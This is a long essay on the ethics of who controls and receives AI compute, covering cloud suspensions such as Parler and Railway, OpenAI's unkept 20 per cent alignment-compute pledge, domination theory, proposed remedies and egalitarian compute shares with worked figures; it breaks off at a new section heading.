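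Supply could not catch up quickly because new chip factories take years to build, and the main makers of high-bandwidth memory had already committed their output for 2026. In the meantime, high prices mostly enrich the people who already own chips, though they still discourage waste and give investors a reason to pay for new factories. A government cap on rents might help today's start-ups, but it could leave later ones with fewer chips.

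The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, based on brokers who arrange such deals, that some developers had too much compute by early December 2026. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that one well-known start-up was reselling spare capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and that the price of multi-year leases had fallen sharply. Anthropic had recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI business.

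Three companies that track chip rents nevertheless found them fairly stable. World Journal suggests that the problem may have been distribution, with some companies holding compute that others wanted. The trackers get most of their figures from smaller cloud firms, though, so their data may not reflect what the hyperscalers charge.

Defenders of markets can fairly point out that the resales moved spare compute to new users without any official ordering it. But some of these companies had reserved more than they needed while Juspay and others were waiting for chips. Long contracts probably made this worse, because a company that fears a shortage has a reason to reserve too much.

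### What owners owe their users

Even if owners may set the terms, they can do so in ways that treat people badly, and one of their duties is to give notice. Under ACM's 2018 code, leaders should take care when they change or remove features that people depend on, warn users long before support ends, and help them move to an alternative. When OpenAI closed Sora, it was free to decide that coding mattered more than video, but it owed Sora's users enough time to save their work.

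Anthropic's subscribers had a stronger complaint, which was that a tool they paid for was suddenly giving them less. A customer who has paid for a month expects the service to stay roughly the same until the month ends. Anthropic could have met that expectation by starting the tighter limits at each customer's next payment, or by offering refunds, unless it needed to act at once to keep the service running.

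The duty to give reasons is less obvious, since nobody expects a shopkeeper to justify the price of bread. But people who use AI often cannot tell how much compute went into an answer, the way a shopper can see that a loaf has got smaller. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, disclosed that the company had lowered a default setting for how its model thinks. Companies should always disclose such changes so that customers can judge whether the price is still worth paying. A company that cuts off a particular customer owes a fuller explanation and, as ACM's 2018 code recommends, some way to complain.

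Owners should also keep their promises. Both ACM codes require this, and people who believe in markets have a particular reason to agree, because markets depend on people keeping agreements. An owner that was free to keep all its compute is less free to do so once it has promised some to someone else.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

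Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Most of this evidence is anonymous, but it fits Leike's public statement.

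Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the share. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could mean that the team would have 20 units to use throughout the four years. It could also mean a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years, or 5 units at a time. OpenAI could even have given the team almost nothing at the start and most of its share in the last year, which ends in July 2027.

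Some American senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote soon afterwards that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". If its compute had grown from 100 units to 400, 20 per cent would be 80 units, compared with 20 units in the most generous reading above. But these efforts could include blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI needs to do anyway to sell its product, whereas the original promise was for research on future systems. Altman did not say how much compute that research had received.

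OpenAI did not owe alignment researchers a fifth of its compute before it made the promise. Afterwards, it was reasonable for people to join the team because of the promise and for outsiders to trust the company more. If the promise later became too expensive, OpenAI should have said so openly and explained what it would do instead. A shortage of chips is a poor excuse for breaking such a promise, because a shortage is when a team most needs a guaranteed share.

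OpenAI could have made the promise much easier to check by pledging a named team a minimum number of H100-hours each quarter and publishing how many the team used. Anyone could then have seen within months whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

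## The view that dependence on a few owners is itself a wrong

OpenAI's safety researchers could not make the company deliver the compute it had promised them. Critics of concentrated ownership object to that kind of dependence even when the owner keeps its word. They think people are unfree if someone else can cut them off at will, however unlikely that is.

### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies his account to AI. On that account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master allows it, and he will probably take care to stay in favour. For Pettit, freedom requires that there be "no doorkeeper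 who can close a door" with little or no penalty.

A start-up that rents chips from a cloud company may be in a similar position. If the cloud company also sells AI, the start-up might drop a plan for a competing product, or keep quiet about a fault in the service, to stay on good terms. Suppose instead that the contract let the cloud company end the service only for listed reasons, and a court could quickly restore it. The company could still switch the chips off, but not at will, so it would dominate the start-up much less.

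Pettit counts interference as a wrong only if someone more or less intends to worsen another person's options. So a customer who rents the last free servers leaves the next customer worse off but does not dominate anyone.

This complaint differs from complaints about price or unequal shares. A laboratory that gets free chips is still dominated if the donor can take them back tomorrow, whereas one that pays too much under a secure five-year contract is overcharged but not dominated. Everybody in a country would also be dominated if one company gave them equal amounts of compute but could stop whenever it liked.

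Even a very large company can be in this position. In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has its own AI business, agreed to lease a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether it was in the contract. The software developer Simon Willison said that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

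Later that month Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" but said SpaceX might need the compute back. The notice period limits SpaceX's power, but on Pettit's view Musk's good intentions don't, because he can change his mind.

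Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject the idea that unused power makes people unfree. They define freedom as the absence of interference, and they can still explain the slave's caution: he is not free to both offend his master and go unpunished. If the master would never punish him, they would say he has lost little freedom. They would judge a cloud company mainly by its record of cutting people off, while Pettit would look first at what the contract and the courts allow it to do.

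Pettit's view seems better suited to compute, because a customer builds a business around a supplier over years and can't predict who will run the supplier during that time. But the view needs a limit, because otherwise any shop free to turn customers away would count as dominating them. It would be sensible to base that limit on how much harm the customer would suffer before finding another supplier.

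### Amazon and Parler

A few days after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. According to the court order in FindLaw's *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, AWS's reason was that Parler had no effective way to remove posts inciting violence and so endangered the public. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

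AWS emailed on 9 January to say it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 the next night. AWS said it had been raising concerns for weeks. Parler replied that nobody had told it of a breach of contract until hours before the suspension, and that AWS had seemed keen to expand their business.

Parler sued and asked the court to make AWS restore its service during the case. One clause of the contract gave a customer 30 days to fix a breach, but the next let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave it that right. The judge refused, and the site stayed offline for about a month.

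Parler mostly objected to AWS's decision to suspend it. It accused AWS of favouring Twitter, where users had posted similar things, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. An objection to AWS's power would be based instead on the contract, whose rules banned content that was "otherwise objectionable". Almost any site with millions of users will contain some, so AWS could have found grounds to suspend most such customers at any time. Someone can think AWS was right about Parler, as the judge apparently did, and still think no company should hold that power over every site it hosts.

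### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its terms of service forbid this. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's report.

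Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed the decision with Israel's defence ministry, but he did not say how much warning it gave or mention any appeal. The unit had little need to appeal, because it appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the newspaper's report and planned to transfer it to AWS, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

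The main public objection was that Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter urging it to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli authorities. They wanted Microsoft to use its power to refuse business, so they were objecting to how it used that power.

Smith defended that power by saying, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer". A critic of domination would find this worrying even if they approved of the result. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had reportedly stored had no say in Microsoft's review and could not have appealed if it had gone the other way.

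### Google Cloud and Railway

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software, and Railway's platform went down for about eight hours. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as a mistake made by an automated process. Some customers' software ran outside Google's data centres, but it failed too because Railway's network depended on systems at Google, a company those customers had probably never thought of as their supplier.

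Railway said Google Cloud suspended its account without warning. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, also reports another version, in which Google had warned the users affected by a sweep against abuse. Railway's only quick recourse was to contact Google. Google restored the account in nine minutes, but took nearly an hour to engage with the wider problem, and the systems took hours to recover.

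If Railway's account is right, nobody defended the decision, so the complaint has to be about Google's power and how Google used it. Domination fits this case imperfectly because nobody at Google seems to have wanted to harm Railway. But someone chose to let software suspend a large customer without a person checking first. Requiring that check for accounts on which many other people depend would be an improvement at little expense.

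### Whether leaving is a protection

The obvious reply to these critics is that unhappy customers can leave. Hamilton, writing mainly about social media and advertising, answers that people can't avoid the big technology companies without extreme sacrifice, and that the companies' political influence affects even those who leave. The first point applies to cloud computing better than the second.

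Competition among cloud providers does little to protect a customer that cannot move before a cut-off ruins it. The Israeli unit apparently could move in time, but Parler could not. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports a survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses, commissioned by Proton, which sells alternatives to American online services. In the survey, 55 per cent said they could not last more than a day without cloud and digital services. Two-thirds said they would switch provider if they lost access, but only 44 per cent had a documented and regularly tested business continuity plan. Proton stands to gain from these fears, and businesses may exaggerate how fragile they are.

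### A duty to serve on equal terms

Pettit suggests reducing domination by protecting the weaker party, regulating what the stronger one does with its resources, or giving the weaker party resources of its own. A duty to serve is mainly a remedy of the second kind. It would treat large cloud companies as common carriers, like railways and telephone companies, which must accept any customer willing to pay and follow the rules.

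The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) argues for duties of this kind in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised to spread "superintelligence" to everybody, and saw government as the main danger to liberty. Goodman replies that his plan leaves a few companies to allocate the compute that everyone's AI would run on. She calls control of compute "a tool of domination". Giving away models does not remove that control, because people still need chips to run them.

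A cloud company under such a duty would publish its prices and conditions and offer competitors the same terms as its own AI teams. Goodman would also make companies disclose how much compute they control, who gets it (including themselves), and on what pricing terms. Without this information, a start-up that waits three months for chips can't tell whether the cloud company has run out of capacity or is keeping the best machines for itself.

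The telephone industry offers some encouragement. In *Should Network-Sharing Rules Reach Big Tech?* (Saxena, 2026), Gigi Sohn, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, said American rules opened the network to about 7,000 dial-up internet providers. Jonathan Nuechterlein, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, disputed how much the rules on leasing parts of the network contributed, but credited common-carrier duties. He also praised the rule that lets customers keep their numbers when they switch companies.

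The equivalent for compute would be a right to take data and software to another cloud in a usable form. With that right, a firm could move in less than the month it now needs. Moving between kinds of chip would be harder, because programs written for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's own software.

A telephone company can usually carry one more call at almost no cost, but a cloud company whose chips are all busy can't serve everyone who asks. The law would also need a rule for dividing the chips.

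The harder objection is that a duty to serve could make a provider help people do wrong. The judge in Parler's case rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host incitement to violence. Lawmakers could exempt illegal uses, but then Microsoft might have had to keep serving the Israeli unit if its surveillance was legal under the applicable law. If they exempted anything a provider found objectionable, the duty would hardly constrain providers.

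A reasonable compromise is to let providers make specific rules in advance and suspend a customer immediately in an emergency, provided that an independent body reviews the suspension within days. AWS could still have cut off Parler on 10 January, and a reviewer who saw the backlog of posts would probably have agreed. Microsoft could still have enforced its ban on mass surveillance. Both companies would lose only the power to make the final decision. Some harm would still occur, because a provider would sometimes have to restore a customer whose conduct its rules did not anticipate.

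### Separating businesses and capping what they own

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, compares cloud companies to railways that own coal mines. In a passage that Lockwood quotes with critical notes, the group argues that such a railway would carry only its own coal or charge competing mines ruinous prices. It suggests separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. Google, for example, might have to sell either its cloud business or the business that develops Gemini.

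Lockwood asks whether the threat is real. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic gives some reason for doubt, since a company with spare chips may earn more by renting them to a rival than by leaving them idle, though that could change once its own models need them. But separation removes only one motive for cutting a customer off, and an independent AWS with no AI business could have suspended Parler just as quickly.

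A cap on holdings would reduce the power itself. The FCC limited how much radio spectrum one mobile company could hold in an area until 2003, and then moved to reviewing large holdings case by case. A government could similarly forbid any company to control more than, say, 20 per cent of the country's AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents. Concentration would be highest if five companies each held exactly that much:

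HHI = 10,000 × 5 × 0.2² = 2,000

That is still above 1,800, the antitrust agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, so a cap would have to be 18 per cent or lower to rule one out. The cap should also count the chips a company can switch off, whoever owns them. A cloud company that leased chips to a customer for ten years under a contract it could not cancel would have given up most of its power over that customer.

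The amount of usable radio spectrum is fixed, but companies can build more data centres. A company that had reached its cap would have to stop building until others caught up, which would be perverse in a shortage. Case-by-case review would avoid this but would give officials more discretion.

Both remedies face the objection that large scale lowers cost. One reason is that customers rarely all need their chips at the same moment. Suppose 25 laboratories each need 100 chips on an average day, with a standard deviation of 30, and want enough to cover two standard deviations above the average. If their needs are independent, the totals are:

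Separate clusters: 25 × (100 + 2 × 30) = 4,000 chips

One shared cluster: 25 × 100 + 2 × 30 × √25 = 2,800 chips

Sharing compute saves 30 per cent, though less when everyone is busy at once, as before a conference deadline. This saving is a good argument against splitting compute into very small holdings, but five national companies would still be large enough to get most of it. It is not an argument against a duty to serve, which leaves the big clusters intact and changes only how their owners may treat customers.

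### Public compute

A government can also reduce dependence by paying for compute itself. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about such schemes. They describe four kinds:

- general-purpose public supercomputers
- public machines built for AI
- networks of smaller centres, public or private
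- vouchers that users spend with commercial clouds

Vouchers are the weakest answer to domination. They make compute cheaper for a start-up, but the same provider can still cut off access, and Davies and Vipra warn that the money may subsidise the dominant firms. Public machines for AI can also entrench monopolies if governments do nothing else about the market, and a state that buys its own cluster still depends on chip suppliers. Networks of small computing centres would spread control most widely, but nobody has tried one on a very large scale.

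Davies and Vipra therefore want governments to keep industry lobbyists away from these schemes, consider attaching conditions to access, and act against concentration at the same time. In *The exclusionary costs of large-scale computing*, Liu and Sakha worry that giving more researchers graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, can tie more of the field to a few suppliers, even though it helps those researchers take part. They found that the share of papers mentioning these chips at one leading conference rose from under 5 per cent in 2011 to over 30 per cent in 2020. They would rather spread the benefits of computing than assume that everyone needs the same hardware.

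Goodman proposes "civic compute credits", under which hyperscalers building data centres would set aside capacity for charities, local governments and schools. She compares them to the channels that American cable companies had to reserve for public use. These groups would still be using a hyperscaler's machines, so the credits would reduce domination only if the company could not withdraw them.

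Critics of public ownership say it replaces one master with another, and governments do cut people off from computing power. Liu and Sakha interviewed Roya Pakzad, a researcher whose sister in Iran could not buy a good graphics processor because of sanctions. Iranians could not use global cloud services either. A ministry that owned all of a country's compute could likewise cut off a university that criticised it.

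Pettit answers that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it. But, as Hamilton notes, a democratic majority can also take away a minority's freedom, so public compute needs the same protections as a private cloud: fixed terms of access, reasons for refusals, and appeals to someone outside the ministry. The objection is serious for those who want public ownership of AI as a whole. It is much weaker against a public cluster that competes with private ones, since a researcher who falls out with either the government or Amazon can still go to the other.

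### Computing that its users govern

Users could also run a cluster together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) bases this idea on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. She found eight features that the ones that lasted tended to share.

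Forty laboratories that bought a cluster together could follow them fairly directly. They would decide who was a member, match each member's use to what it contributed and to local conditions, and let members vote on the rules. Monitors who answered to the members would check the usage records. A laboratory that took too much would first get a warning, then a lower place in the queue, and would lose access only if it persisted. A small panel would settle disputes quickly, the government would recognise the group's right to run itself, and several such groups could join in a larger federation.

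The vote matters most for domination, because members then help choose the people who can cut them off. Garrido-Merchán also counts public programmes such as Europe's shared supercomputers as commons. That seems generous, since a researcher who applies for time on a government's machine has no vote on how it is run.

A laboratory may try to free-ride by using the machines without paying its share of the repairs. Members can also gang up on an unpopular colleague, so even this arrangement needs a way to appeal to someone outside the group. Almost no group of users could afford the chips for the largest training runs. The forty laboratories could escape a cloud company's power to suspend them, but they would still depend on Nvidia or one of its few competitors to replace worn-out chips.

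## The view that everyone is owed a share of compute

Egalitarians think each person has a claim to a share of compute, which means that others owe it to her, not only that she would benefit from it. A contract that guaranteed a villager one minute of chip time a year would protect her from domination, at least over that minute, because nobody could take it away. Egalitarians would still object that she had almost no compute, even if nobody had mistreated her.

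### Equal shares, enough for everyone, or the worst off first

Lundgard (2020) explains in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that any principle for sharing things out combines a measure, which is what people receive, with a rule for dividing it. People who say everyone has a claim to compute agree on the measure but often have different rules in mind.

Under equality, everyone should have the same amount of compute. Under sufficiency, everyone should have enough, and inequalities above that level don't matter in themselves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this rule for money in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Under priority, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, a view Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995).

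Suppose a country can give everyone 10 hours of chip time a month. Another policy would attract more chips, leaving the poorer half of the population with 12 hours each and the richer half with 40. The equal policy is better on the equality view, while the unequal one is better on the priority view because it gives the poorer half more. On the sufficiency view, either policy is acceptable if people need 8 hours, but only the unequal one is if they need 11.

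Valuing equality also implies some reason to switch off the richer half's extra chips, which would make the shares more equal without helping anyone. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, so they can regret the gap and still favour leaving the chips on.

It is less obvious why a government should divide compute rather than money or schooling. John Rawls judged societies by how they distribute primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want, including income, wealth, opportunities, rights and liberties. A supporter of compute shares could argue that compute belongs on the list because almost any plan of life will soon require some. Alternatively, compute could be one more thing that people buy with their income, like shoes. This second view seems better as long as people can live well without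 AI and money can buy it.

Amartya Sen objected to Rawls's measure in a 1979 lecture because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He wanted to compare their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. By that standard, giving everyone the same token allowance would not treat everyone equally. Language models have often split Burmese or Amharic text into several times as many tokens as the same text in English, so a Burmese speaker gets less done with the same allowance. A blind person who uses AI to describe the street may need far more tokens than a sighted neighbour to cross town equally well.

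Each rule therefore depends on a different claim about compute. Equal shares make most sense if people use compute to compete, so that one person's large share makes another's worth less. Sufficiency depends only on people needing some compute to live a decent life. Priority depends on compute helping the worst off more than anything else that costs the same, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

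### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman suggested something close to equal shares in May 2024. He wondered on the All-In podcast whether people might one day receive a "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research. People would then own part of what the AI could produce.

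OpenAI later turned to the idea of a public wealth fund, which would give citizens a share of the returns from AI to spend as they chose. A fund and a slice of compute protect people against different risks. If GPT-7 did much of the world's paid work, a person with a slice of it would have something valuable to sell. If a rival's model replaced GPT-7, the slice would be worth little, while a fund that held stock in many companies would lose much less.

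OpenAI also wants to spread access. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that AI should be available to everyone "as much as they need", and that they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The phrase "as much as they need" suggests a standard of sufficiency rather than equal shares, since people need different amounts. But this is a company's aim, and nobody could enforce it as a tenant can enforce a lease.

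In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the law lecturer Kevin Frazier (2026) calls Altman's vision worth exploring but warns that relying on a single private company would give that company too much control. Critics of domination would share this concern.

### Unequal AI budgets at home and in court

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the journalist James O'Malley (2026) describes running out of tokens on his $20-a-month ChatGPT plan and then having to wait hours or even days before he can use it again. A $100 plan would give him five times as much, but he would have to give up things like Netflix to afford it. A token costs the same on both plans, so how much AI people get depends directly on how much they can spend.

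O'Malley admits that his own problem is only annoying. He worries more about what happens to poorer people if AI turns out to be as useful as its most optimistic developers hope and compute stays scarce and expensive. The intelligence a person could apply to a task would then be their own brain plus the compute they could pay for. Richer people might have software agents that managed their money and negotiated with the government over benefits, while the people who most depend on benefits would be least able to afford such agents.

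The condition about expense may not hold for ordinary tasks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best models. If so, a poor person could soon afford an agent that fills in a benefits form well. The rich would still have better agents, but that would matter only where people compete.

Court cases are a contest of this kind, and Frazier's best example of what he calls a "tokenocracy", in which justice and opportunity go to the people with the largest AI budgets. Most tenants have no lawyer, though their landlords do. Frazier reports that having a lawyer reduces the likelihood of removal in American deportation cases by 35 percentage points. He thinks AI could supply some of the missing help, and cites a Stanford study in which law professors compared answers to complex legal questions and preferred AI's to other professors'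 75 per cent of the time. But large law firms are building their own AI models, while people who represent themselves are unsure whether they may use AI.

The deportation figure suggests that some help is much better than none, although people who find lawyers may also have stronger cases. The figure is weaker evidence that AI would help, since answering a professor's question is easier than finding the right document before a hearing. Help for one side can also be cancelled out by help for the other. If a tenant uses AI to check her lease and her landlord then uses it to search all of the court's past judgments, she may be no better off than before. A guaranteed minimum of compute could stop her from losing by default, but it wouldn't make the contest equal.

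Frazier nevertheless proposes a minimum, the Token Floor. Congress would create a fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and every American would get a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. The money could come from a charge on large AI developers' revenue or from an existing fund that subsidises broadband. Frazier imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord, her insurer and her biggest competitor all use AI to her disadvantage, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With the allowance, she could get legal advice or plan her business, and if one provider treated her badly, she could take her tokens to another.

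### What an equal share would buy

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Dividing all 20 million among 8 billion people gives:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 400 people per chip

24 × 60 ÷ 400 = 3.6 minutes of chip time per person per day

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the stock as 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make an equal share 3.1 minutes a day. Both figures are now too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that rate throughout 2026, the stock is about 52 million H100-equivalents, and an equal share is about 9 minutes a day.

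A share of 3.6 minutes a day comes to 1.8 hours a month, which would rent for about $10 at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used. Nobody could train a frontier model with their share alone, since training GPT-4 once would take a year's shares from about 850,000 people.

The share goes much further when it is used to run a finished model. Epoch AI calculated how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a very capable open-weight model. It worked out how long the chips would take to read a request and write 1,000 tokens in reply, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs of a similar model. Long requests take much more computation and are typical of software agents, which have to keep track of a whole project.

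| Length of each request | Output tokens a second, worldwide | Output tokens per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 7 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 2 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 150,000 |

An equal share would be plenty for conversation, since even 150,000 tokens is about as much text as a novel, but it would be small for agents. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used roughly 1 million output tokens a day, assuming requests of 25,000 tokens. With requests of that length, a person's monthly share would last a Meta employee two days.

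OpenAI's chips give a rough idea of how many might be needed to give everyone "enough" compute. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and used them both for research and to serve around a billion users. That is one chip for every 590 users. Giving 8 billion people the same would take 13.6 million chips, about two-thirds of the world's stock at the time. There are therefore already enough chips to give everyone access to something like the ChatGPT of 2025, although many of its users use it very little.

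The wording of the entitlement matters because the stock of compute is growing so fast. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a forecast that the number of AI chips will rise tenfold by the end of 2028. By then, a right to 3.6 minutes a day would be a tenth of an equal share or less, whereas a right to a fixed fraction of the world's compute would grow with the stock. Someone who believes in sufficiency could accept the 3.6 minutes as long as that still met people's needs.

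### Where the chips are

The actual distribution is extremely unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives estimates from customs records, which suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the 20 million H100-equivalents were spread in those proportions, the shares would be:

| Place | People per H100-equivalent | Chip time per resident per day |
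|---|---|---|
| United States | about 24 | about 1 hour |
| China | about 700 | about 2 minutes |
| Everywhere else | about 1,700 | about 50 seconds |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large clusters are open to remote customers, so the people who live near a cluster may not be the ones who use it. A student in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. But a government can enforce its rules much more easily on a data centre in its own territory. Kenya could not make a company in Virginia submit a model for inspection before training it.

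In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped where developers could rent AI chips. In October 2023 they used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list every cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area) and record which of Nvidia's main AI chips customers could rent there. The companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions in 30 countries offered any of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. Only nine regions offered the H100, the best chip at the time, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

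The researchers sorted countries into three groups by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North had H100s or A100s, the previous generation, which are suitable for training. It had 17 members, counting Hong Kong separately from China.
- The Compute South, with 13 members, had only the older V100, which can run finished models but may be too slow to train new ones. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were in this group.
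- The Compute Desert was every other country, with no such chips to rent.

The names are slightly misleading, since India was in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South. The census also counted regions, not chips, so a region with a few A100s counted the same as one with thousands. It left out Google's own chips, private clusters and government machines. Finland was in the Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors. The map is a better guide to where a start-up could rent chips than to how many chips a country had.

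American export controls explain why China had older chips, but not why Brazil did. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that cloud companies keep their best chips in a few places, near their first big customers in the United States, because distance matters little for training. The companies spread older chips more widely because distance matters more when a model answers users, who notice a delay. If the experts are right, training chips may stay concentrated even after they become plentiful.

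The New York Times used the Oxford researchers' updated data in June 2025 and counted only 32 countries with AI data centres. The 2023 count was 30, though the two counts may have used different definitions.

### Sharing the benefits between countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that rich countries and AI companies could share with poorer countries. The first is the resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and trained people. The second is access to finished systems, through applications or open-weight models. The third is the money from AI, for instance part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on those profits.

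The best thing to give depends on the purpose. If a government wants to reduce poverty abroad, money or a good farming application may do more than chips. But a country that wants a say in how AI develops has a stronger reason to ask for compute and training, because money would leave it just as dependent on foreign systems.

Leading states may also share AI to win allies, or offer it to countries that accept common safety rules. Such bargains can be good for both sides, but an egalitarian would say that poorer countries should not have to trade their votes for something others already owe them. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. The United States has often restricted access instead, as with the country quotas in its Diffusion Rule.

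They also point out that sharing could spread dangerous abilities. That risk seems greater with compute than with money, because a recipient of chips could train a model that nobody has tested. Sharing could also be redundant, since people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Dennis and colleagues would start with basic digital infrastructure and applications that serve development goals, which carry little risk.

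Poorer countries could instead pool their compute, much like the forty laboratories. Speakers at a discussion reported by Duke University thought this was technically feasible but would be hard to govern, because members would have to agree on what is fair and who sets priorities when demand exceeds supply. Some governments are buying chips on their own, and India's plan for more than 38,000 public chips is among the most ambitious.

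### Would something else serve people better?

Cash would probably do more for the poorest people than a share of compute. An equal share would rent for $10 a month, which is about a ninth of the income of someone who lives on $3 a day, and she may need medicine more than compute. Altman's version would let her sell her share, but she would have to find a buyer, and a broker would take a cut.

Supporters can reply that compute isn't always available to buy, as when Indian companies waited months for chips, and that a fixed cash grant buys less chip time when rents rise. A grant of compute protects people against such shortages, but it loses value when rents fall.

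The case for giving people compute instead of cash is stronger for particular uses. When a government owes a defendant a fair trial, it pays for a lawyer rather than giving the defendant the money. An allowance of tokens for legal help would work the same way. This argument supports something much narrower than universal basic compute, since nobody has a similar claim to tokens for making holiday videos. It also counts against letting people resell their allowance, because a tenant who sold hers in March would have no help if she got an eviction notice in April.

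Compute is also of little use to people who lack electricity, an internet connection or the skills to use it. OpenAI's data centres have about 1,100 watts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent, so one person's share, a 400th of a chip, takes about 2.8 watts continuously. That would run a small LED lamp, which a family with no electric light would surely prefer. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* summarises a panel whose participants similarly stressed investing in people and local start-ups as well as hardware.

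This objection is right about what should come first. A child who can't read needs a teacher before a library, but she still has a claim to the library. People can also need less equipment than the objection implies. The same panel discussed AI tools that work through WhatsApp in places with poor connections, where people may already have a phone and know how to send a message.

For most individuals, access to a finished model may be enough. Maria has no use for 3.6 minutes of an H100, but she could use a chatbot that doesn't stop after five exchanges. Frazier's Token Floor would provide that, as would Altman and Pachocki's personal AGI. A cheap service that runs an open-weight model might also be enough.

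Groups sometimes need more than access to a finished chatbot. For example, people whose language existing models handle badly may want to adapt a model themselves, which they couldn't do by pooling chatbot subscriptions. If a million speakers pooled equal shares of compute, they would have 2,500 H100s. At 30 per cent of top speed, those chips could repeat the larger of the two "sovereign AI" training runs described earlier, which took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, in about a week.

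## Does owning most of the compute give power over others?

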